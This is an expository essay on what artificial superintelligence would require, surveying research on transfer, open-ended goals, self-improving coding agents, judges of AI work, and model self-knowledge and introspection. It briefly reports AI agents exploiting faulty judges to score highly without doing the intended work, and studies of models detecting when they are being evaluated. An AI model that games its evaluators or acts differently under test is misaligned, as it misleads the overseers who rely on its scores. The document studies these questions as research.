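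Self-supervised learning is also already part of present designs, since predicting the next word is a form of it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit self-supervised learning with the rise of GPT models. They want to change what the network predicts. They also reject the idea that any one architecture will be best for everything, so their proposal doesn't depend on LeCun's preferred design.

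The case for extending present designs rests on how earlier limits were overcome. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that years of larger pretraining runs brought little progress on ARC-AGI-1, and that models which answer without reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. Reasoning models, which kept the basic network, made rapid progress. Outsiders first got GPT-3 to write out its reasoning, and OpenAI later built this technique into its o1 model. Memory could also move from scaffolding into training. This history is evidence against both the view that scaling alone is enough and the view that each new ability requires developers to start over.

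### Whether ASI needs transfer

None of these experiments shows that ASI requires transfer between distant subjects. Developers can also train a model directly on many subjects, and enough direct training could make transfer unnecessary. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides 92,000 problems for such training in six areas (mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables), each with its own automatic checker. Nobody has such a checker for diplomacy, or for a science that doesn't exist yet, so an ASI would need to transfer skills to these areas from elsewhere or learn from very little experience. Transfer is therefore useful in every area and probably hard to do without in those that lack a checker, but the evidence for transfer is weakest in those areas.

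Long research projects make some form of lasting memory easier to defend as a requirement, but that memory could be a searchable record instead of a change to the weights. The approach that won first place for papers in ARC Prize's 2026 competition gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. Developers could also train each new model on what the last one learned. Notes work well for facts and rules that a model can write down, but they may work less well for skills that people often can't explain, such as recognizing a promising research idea.

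A direct test would give two copies of a model the same series of unfamiliar research projects over several months. One copy would have fixed weights and a searchable record of its work, and the other would also update its weights after each project. If the copy with fixed weights fell further behind with every project, notes would not be enough, and developers would need a way to update the weights without making the model forget what it had already learned. If it kept up, superintelligence might be possible with weights that stay fixed between training runs.

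## Experiments on open-ended goals

In a test like that, people would still choose the research projects. Some researchers think a superintelligence would have to find its own, since human knowledge has grown because people kept coming up with new questions. But "having its own goals" can mean three different things:

1. The AI pursues a goal that someone gave it, for a long time.
2. The AI chooses its own sub-goals, which are steps toward a goal that someone gave it.
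3. The AI forms new final goals, which it pursues for their own sake.

Suppose a company asks an AI to design a better battery. If the AI works on this for a year, it is pursuing a given goal for a long time. If it decides to build a simulator of battery chemistry first, it has chosen a sub-goal, which it would drop if it found a quicker route. If it discovers an odd crystal and keeps studying it after learning that the crystal is useless for batteries, it has formed a new final goal.

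METR's time horizons partly measure the ability to keep pursuing a given goal. Current models also choose sub-goals, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its own planning programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Setting new final goals is a separate ability, and much of the dispute is about whether superintelligence needs it.

### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of endless discovery. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

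- *Novelty:* for any t and any later artifact T, there is an artifact T′ further in the future that is even harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability:* seeing more artifacts makes later ones easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

The invented errors below show how three systems would do.

| System | Artifacts seen | Error for artifact 5 | Error for artifact 6 | Error for artifact 7 |
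|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended inventor | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Open-ended inventor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Random noise | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random noise | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved game | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inventor's later artifacts are harder to predict, but studying the earlier ones helps. Noise, such as static on a television, fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns how often a pixel is white, which reduces the prediction error to some minimum, but the seventh picture is no harder to predict than the fifth. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and always makes the same move in the same position also fails the novelty condition, because after a few games the observer can predict everything it will do. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels may go on surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier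 channels don't help to predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which already knows them all. It also depends on how long the observer watches, since a system can be open-ended for a month and then stop producing anything new.

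Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because during training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had learned from its earlier strategies. But people had given it the goal of winning at Go, and that goal never changed. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense without forming new final goals.

### Whether superintelligence has to be open-ended

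Hughes and colleagues argue that an ASI must be able to keep accumulating new knowledge and technology, because people do this and an ASI can by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any human.

This is convincing if "open-ended" means able to make new discoveries for a very long time. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires that novelty never run out, whereas the ASI threshold of Genewein and colleagues covers only ten years of expert work. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. If an ASI's discoveries became too difficult for people to understand, they would no longer be learnable, and the system would stop being open-ended for human observers even though it would still be superintelligent.

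Hughes and colleagues also argue that training on ever-larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce open-endedness. A model that only reproduced the patterns in a dataset could no longer surprise an observer who had fully learned them. And people rarely record how they made their discoveries, including the ideas they gave up on, so a model can't easily learn the process from text. Hughes and colleagues would have AI gather its own evidence, as scientists do. This is a good argument against relying on pretraining alone, but a weaker one against current models, which also learn by reinforcement and can run experiments. These methods still require some way to tell which results are good.

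### Goals and judges in four systems

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. For *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) wrote a simple language for goals and rules, which software used to generate the tasks. One rule might replace a yellow sphere with a purple cube when the sphere came near a black cube. The agent often couldn't see such rules and had to discover them by trial and error. It received a reward whenever the goal condition was true. A separate program chose which tasks the agent practiced, giving priority to those at the edge of the agent's ability.

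AdA's weights stayed fixed during testing, but it remembered its earlier attempts at the same task. It improved with more attempts on over 80 percent of unfamiliar tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty of its abilities began to plateau after about a month of training, because the tasks weren't rich enough and the network was too small. The AdA team's experiments support this explanation, since both a larger network and a larger pool of tasks improved the results. Scaling could therefore postpone the plateau, but somebody would also have to keep enriching the world, and AdA couldn't pursue goals outside the language the team used to define them.

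AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the model then works on the best ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user writes the problem description and the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. One of its first successes was a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard fast method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and matched it for 38.

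In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It equaled the best known results on most of them and improved several. Sometimes it stopped well short of what it could do. In a search for the smallest set of points with a certain property, it at first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. When the researchers ran it again and told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it improved immediately and eventually matched the known result. They also found that it worked much better for users who were experts on the problem. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool when a problem requires a deep new insight.

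AlphaEvolve has also helped develop AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit for the company's next generation of AI chips and, in two days, found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve can therefore contribute to recursive self-improvement even though it doesn't decide what to improve.

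The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) used tests instead. The experiment started with one simple coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two tools and the software connecting them. In each round, a fixed rule picked an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a change and rewrote its code. The new version took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

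After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software problems, up from 20 percent. It had gained more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests the later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at programming. But the language model's weights never changed, and people chose the test and the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

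Programming is a special case because an agent that gets better at it also gets better at rewriting itself, which would not be true of writing poems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built agents with two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies agents, and let each agent rewrite both. They tested these agents on programming, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, designing rewards for a simulated robot, and grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

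Accuracy at predicting paper acceptances rose from 0 to 71 percent. That overstates the gain, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would have scored about 50. When moved to mathematics grading, agents that had developed on papers and robots scored 0 at first, but their best descendants reached 63 percent after 50 rounds of changes, while the original agent's descendants remained at 0. Transferring only the part that modifies agents worked almost as well as transferring both parts, so it was mostly the ability to improve agents that carried over. That part had developed ways to record past changes and track which ones had helped.

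This is real, though limited, evidence for the kind of feedback that Good and Chalmers described. But the advantage seems to have been mainly in speed. In runs of 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 64 percent and agents that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Hyperagents* concludes that the experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

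| System | Who set the goal? | What judged success? | Did progress level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Researchers wrote the goal language and software generated the tasks | An automatic check of the goal condition | Yes, after about a month |
| AlphaEvolve | The user | The user's evaluation function | On some problems, below the best known result |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers chose programming benchmarks | The benchmarks' tests | Not clearly in 80 rounds, and nobody tested a longer run |
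| Hyperagents | Researchers chose four kinds of task | Program tests, a simulator, and human decisions and grades | Apparently in mathematics grading, with 63 percent after 50 rounds and 64 after 200 |

Other successors change different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent revises its code using records of earlier revisions, without scores from the tasks it will later perform. This makes the agent less dependent on a benchmark, but people still designed the search and stopped it after ten generations.

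None of these systems formed a new final goal, but they had little opportunity to, because the researchers had fixed the judge and an agent that pursued something else would have scored worse. The plateaus are more informative. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rapid saturation as the usual pattern when AI tries to improve itself without help. Most of these loops use a language model with fixed weights, so they test what better scaffolding can do, not what would happen if each generation could also train a better model.

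### Judging work that is better than people's

An open-ended search needs a way to judge which results to keep and build on. For the search to go beyond the human level, those judgments must stay reliable beyond that level.

The judge doesn't need to be superhuman in fields where a proof checker or a stopwatch can evaluate the results. But *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve can make discoveries only in fields that have such evaluators.

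When an agent is scored against human judgments, those judgments can limit how well it performs. An agent with a perfect score in the paper-review experiment would have predicted every decision that conferences made, including the bad ones. An agent would lose a point for accepting a brilliant paper that the reviewers had rejected. The robot experiment did not have this limit, because the simulator measured how high the robot raised its body.

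AI agents have repeatedly exploited faulty judges to get high scores without doing what people intended. Even without exploitation, a judge's errors become a serious problem in a large search. Suppose a system generates a million ideas, of which ten are real improvements. The judge accepts all ten, but it also accepts one in every thousand bad ideas. It will then accept about 1,010 ideas, of which only about 1 percent are real improvements. A judge with this error rate would be excellent for checking a few dozen human proposals. But if the system builds its next generation on the accepted ideas, most of the supposed progress will be false.

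A model can also be trained by judging its own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained this way with models trained using correct answers. The self-trained models were usually 8 to 13 percent behind. They became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but hardly more likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts, so they had mostly become more reliable at problems they could already solve. One method, in which a model with 12 billion weights revised its answers, performed 98.5 percent as well as training with correct answers. Larger models may therefore need less outside help, though the experiments used problems with known answers.

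Even where experiments can correct the judge, someone has to decide what to measure. Checking that results are correct doesn't show that they are worth having. For example, a system that explored all of mathematics could prove pointless theorems forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore want people to be able to understand and direct open-ended systems, which becomes harder as the systems' discoveries become more advanced.

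### Productive desires

The philosopher Karim Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg think that some systems could never acquire general goals on their own. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, distinguish beliefs from desires. An agent can acquire new beliefs by learning. New desires, however, must come either from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Their argument then has three steps:

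1. To act in many different contexts, a general agent needs "productive desires", which can direct behavior across those contexts.
2. An agent cannot derive productive desires from unproductive ones.
3. A system without productive desires therefore cannot become a general agent by improving itself.

Their example is the game-playing program AlphaZero. However much it improved, they argue, it would not suddenly start acting in the wider world.

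That conclusion is plausible, but it isn't clear that desires are the reason. AlphaZero has information only about board positions and can only make moves. If it also understood the world and could send emails, its desire to win at chess might lead it to rent more computers, bribe its opponent or study psychology. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that this desire would then have been productive all along. But in that case, whether a desire is productive depends on what the agent knows and can do. An agent can improve both by learning, so the second step would no longer rule out much.

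The experiments are consistent with the argument but don't test it well. The hyperagents became better at improving agents in an unfamiliar subject without acquiring any new final goal, because people gave them the new task. This suggests that abilities can broaden while goals stay the same. To test the claim about desires, researchers would have to let a system change its own evaluator, then find out whether any new goal was a new final goal or only a means to an old one. They don't yet have a reliable way to tell which it is.

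The argument also allows an outside influence to create productive desires, and training is such an influence. Developers train language models to follow instructions on almost any subject. If a model can be said to have desires, a general disposition to do what the user asks seems to be a productive desire. An AGI built from such a model would have this disposition from the start, so the argument doesn't show that an AGI couldn't become an ASI. It is better evidence that a narrow system couldn't become a superintelligent general agent by itself.

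### Superintelligence without goals of its own

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote early work on nanotechnology, argues that superintelligence needn't be an agent with its own aims. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes what he calls comprehensive AI services. One service might translate languages, another might design bridges, and others would develop new services when people asked for them. Together they could perform every task at a superhuman level. AI research consists of tasks too, so services could also speed up AI development. In Drexler's account, such a system can provide agents, but they don't drive its progress.

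AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's model well. It improves the chips and algorithms that people ask it to improve, and we can explain this without supposing that it cares about chips. The model less accurately describes what companies are building, since they now sell general agents that choose many of their own steps. Drexler acknowledges that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behavior from emerging in a system of services.

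In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues went further in removing agency. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act to bring anything about. People could ask it which experiment would be most informative and then decide whether to run that experiment.

Research requires choosing what to do next, but a system can recommend a sub-goal without pursuing it. It could even recommend which scientific problems are most worth solving, which an ASI should do better than people. For that it would need a good model of what people value, which it could have without any values of its own.

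The greater difficulty is speed. One person approving each of the 2.7 million messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof, at one per minute, would have needed about five years without a break. An ASI couldn't work much faster than people if it had to wait for approval at every step. People would have to approve whole plans instead and let the system choose the smaller steps.

### What only an autonomous superintelligence would need

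An ASI must be able to work on a given goal for a long time and find good sub-goals, whether it pursues them itself or recommends them to someone else. It must also be able to keep producing new results for as long as the work requires and to judge them reliably in nearly every field, which is the least certain of these abilities.

An autonomous ASI would also have to decide what to work on when nobody had given it a task. It would need a final goal broad enough that it could always find new projects to pursue, such as advancing science or making a company profitable. Its developers could supply this goal, deliberately or by accident during training, and the goal wouldn't have to change as the system became more capable. Even an autonomous ASI therefore wouldn't need to form new final goals, unless "autonomous" means that it must be the source of its own ultimate aims, which is a stricter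 standard than most people would apply to each other.

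## Self-awareness and conscious experience

An AI that worked on its own for months would have to decide which problems to attempt and notice when its work was going wrong. Both require some knowledge of itself, and some people conclude that a superintelligence would have to be self-aware. That word can mean several things:

- *Knowing what one can do.* Before starting on a proof, a system can estimate how likely it is to finish.
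- *Knowing one's situation.* A system can tell which tools it has, for instance, or whether it is taking a test or working for a customer.
- *Reporting internal states.* A system can correctly describe something about its own computation that isn't visible in the text it reads or writes.
- *Having conscious experience.* There is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like for a person to see red.

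Self-awareness and conscious experience can occur separately. A chess program that estimates its chance of winning has some information about its own abilities, but few people think it has experiences.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a passage quoted in *AI AS IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), he calls this definition "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). Under this definition, a superintelligence would need conscious experience only if nothing could perform that well without it.

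### Knowing what one can do

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on unsolved mathematics. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with an estimate for each. They then removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 62 percent, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

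The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. If one picks a solved and an unsolved problem at random, there is a 71 percent chance that the model had rated the solved one higher, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing power should therefore start with the problems it rated highest, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

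The model chose the problems itself, which may make it look more overconfident than it is. Even if its estimates were right on average across all problems, a list of the ones it rated highly would include many it had overrated. The ranking result is also uncertain, because several of the nine solutions used the same argument.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that, like people, they were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This would be a problem for a would-be superintelligence, because its most valuable work would be on the hardest problems.

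*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Some models, but not all, became more realistic after failing.

Some of the overconfidence comes from training and prompting. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that training models to follow instructions harms their calibration. Models were up to 26 percent more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore made the model's confidence more accurate, without retraining or redesign.

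### Knowing one's situation

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including several that involve knowing about themselves or their surroundings. In one test, the model reads a text and judges whether its answer would probably be part of an evaluation of its capabilities. In another, it chooses the plan it could carry out, such as persuading someone with thoughtful messages rather than with its good looks.

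Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better. Thirty-six people took a shorter version of the test. The best model scored 66.8 on it, about the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. The median model beat people only at recognizing whether it was in an evaluation or in normal use. Most models were much weaker than people at monitoring their own thinking.

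The overall scores combine very different tests. Li and colleagues measure "self-image" by asking a model questions ten times each, such as what its favorite ice cream flavor is, and rewarding consistent answers. A program that always gave the same answer would get full marks. The test for recognizing evaluations is more relevant, but the benchmark reports only accuracy, which combines hits and false alarms, so it doesn't show how often a model mistakes a real request for a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests specifically whether leading models notice that they are being evaluated.

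An ASI would need information about its situation to make workable plans. Developers can supply much of this in a few sentences of instructions, such as the date, its budget and a list of its tools. It is harder to build a model that can detect when those instructions are out of date.

### Reporting internal states

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can describe an inner life convincingly without any access to their own computation. Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the report changes.

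In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect and name concepts inserted into their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The experiments were first published in 2025. He recorded a model's activations while it read a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, a technique called concept injection. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept.

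At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A "yes" was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contained an injection and the model missed 80 percent of them, the chance of an injection after a "no" would still be 44 percent.

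Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. He asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. However, the models depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When he asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 trials with an injection suggested introspection.

Another of his experiments tested whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones, which is closer to something it might need in its work. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's previous answer, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that answer, it accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently judged by its earlier internal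 state and not only by the text.

### What the models detect

Later experiments suggest that models often detect a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer (one of the network's successive stages), Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections, but it named at most 13.9 percent of the concepts correctly at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

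The models may not even recognize the disturbance as internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections. They still couldn't tell injections from prompt manipulations when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. These results are consistent with the models detecting that something is odd, rather than inspecting their own activations.

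Small models may not even detect injections when they appear to. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injection made an 8-billion-weight Llama model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. They therefore switched to a test in which the model has to identify which of several numbered sentences they disturbed, because a general bias toward "yes" can't help it do that.

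*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with nine sentences. OLMo 3 32B, an open model that had only been pretrained, picked the right sentence 89.6 percent of the time at the best setting, compared with the 11.1 percent expected from guessing. But a simple outside program, trained to read the model's activations, was right 99.1 percent of the time. The program could beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance is so easy to detect that a model can report it without any broad ability to examine its own thinking.

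| Model | Task | Correct | False alarms, or chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Detect and name an injected concept | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | Detect an injection | 53.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 8B, best setting (Hahami and colleagues) | Find the disturbed sentence among five | About 88% | 20% by chance |
| OLMo 3 32B, best setting (Rubin and colleagues) | Find the disturbed sentence among nine | 89.6% | 11.1% by chance |

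Other researchers have tested self-knowledge without injections. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests it had information the second one lacked. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

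### Scale, training and design

In Hahami and colleagues' tests with five sentences, larger Llama models were better at finding the disturbed sentence. A model with 1 billion weights did no better than chance, one with 3 billion reached about 65 percent, and one with 8 billion reached about 88 percent. Training on the task also helped. In a version with ten sentences, it raised the smallest model's average across many settings from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, though the 8-billion-weight model reached only 28.3 percent after similar training. The skill may be narrow. On a related task, judging which of two injections was stronger, training raised the smallest model's average from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

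The evidence that scale improves detection is weaker in larger models. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were the best at detecting injections, but among the other Claude models capability didn't strongly predict success. Training after pretraining seems to matter more. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Google's Gemma3-27B couldn't detect injections after pretraining alone. It reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there had been one. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce the ability.

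They also traced how the trained Gemma model detects disturbances. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other components, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". The model's training to refuse certain requests, which may also teach models to deny having thoughts, had hidden part of this ability. When they removed the internal signal for refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise found that separate components influence whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it.

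None of these gains required a new architecture. Current networks can report some facts about their own activations, and developers can train them to do it better. Nobody has shown that such training would let a model explain a long chain of its own reasoning accurately.

### Whether self-improvement needs a self-model

A system that rewrites itself seems to need a description of what it is rewriting. In Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, this description has to be complete. The machine runs an ordinary program for its task alongside a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its environment, the reward it should maximize, and all of its code, including the proof searcher. The machine rewrites itself once it proves that making a particular change now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one.

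For example, the machine might consider a faster method of sorting lists. It would have to prove that its program sorts often enough for the time saved to justify the change. To do this, it would need to know how its own code uses sorting. As Genewein and colleagues note, Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit the machine. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could miss changes that would help.

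Self-improvement doesn't have to rely on proofs, however. The self-modifying coding agents used tests instead, which require much less self-knowledge, and natural selection improved brains without any. A self-model mainly shortens the search, because an agent that knows why it failed can try a few sensible changes instead of thousands of random ones. Genewein and colleagues add that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning only that the process acts on itself.

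AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, has no accurate self-model. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. It is defined as being outside the world, receiving observations from it and sending actions to it. It can't correctly represent the possibility that one of those actions would destroy the machine it runs on.

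In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a fix in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can be uncertain about itself as well as the rest of its world. It can also reason that other agents running a similar algorithm will probably act as it does, which allows forms of cooperation that the original theory rules out. Like AIXI, the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.

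An agent can therefore have the highest possible score without a self-model, as long as the agent isn't part of the environments the score covers. Real machines are always part of their environment. They share a power supply and a budget with the rest of the world, and other agents react to them. A real ASI would need at least a rough model of itself to plan well, but that model could be a set of facts about its code, abilities and resources, without any conscious experience.

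### The abstraction barrier

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that even forming a concept requires experience. In Lerchner's account, to form the concept of red, someone has to see many red things, ignore their differences and keep what the experiences have in common. A program can group similar data points and calculate the center of each group, but Lerchner regards that center as just a compressed address, because no experience of red connects the data points.

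The same argument applies to the computer's symbols. Voltages inside a chip vary continuously, and someone has to decide that slightly different ones all count as a 1. Lerchner calls whoever does this the mapmaker, and argues that it must be an agent with experiences. Computation would then depend on experience and couldn't produce it, however large the computer. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, objects that biological brains aren't magical. Lerchner could agree, since he allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup, though never because of the program it runs.

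*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that Lerchner mainly argues against the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, consider a further possibility, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. If computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent, these models might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

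Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model would not know about calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

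That seems right, but no person could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took people centuries, better instruments and many experiments. The model's failure could be due to a lack of evidence rather than a lack of conscious experience. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. He said in 2025 that AI clearly couldn't do this yet. Even if an AI failed his test, that wouldn't show it failed because it lacked consciousness.

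The argument also uses "concept" in two senses. *The Abstraction Fallacy* defines a genuine concept as one based on conscious experience, so an unconscious machine can't have one. But superintelligence depends on performance. A machine could group its data in a way nobody had thought of, and use the grouping to predict experiments better than any existing theory. The predictions would be just as good if Lerchner declined to call that grouping a concept.

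Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, describe a simple learning agent that forms concepts, which they define by what an agent can do with them. The agent infers that its environment contains variables it can't observe, and uses what it has learned in new situations. Newton also inferred something unseen from its effects when he developed the concept of gravity, though that was a far larger step.

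The remedy Genewein and colleagues suggest also counts against the idea that experience is necessary. They think AI may have to form new abstractions from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the physical world. A computer connected to cameras and a laboratory would still be a computer, so if this worked, computation would have produced new concepts without an experiencing agent.

### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

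Two mathematical results from 2026 provide a test of sorts. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give one fewer pair than there are points, and a square grid gives almost two pairs per point. Finer grids do slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than those. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

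The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

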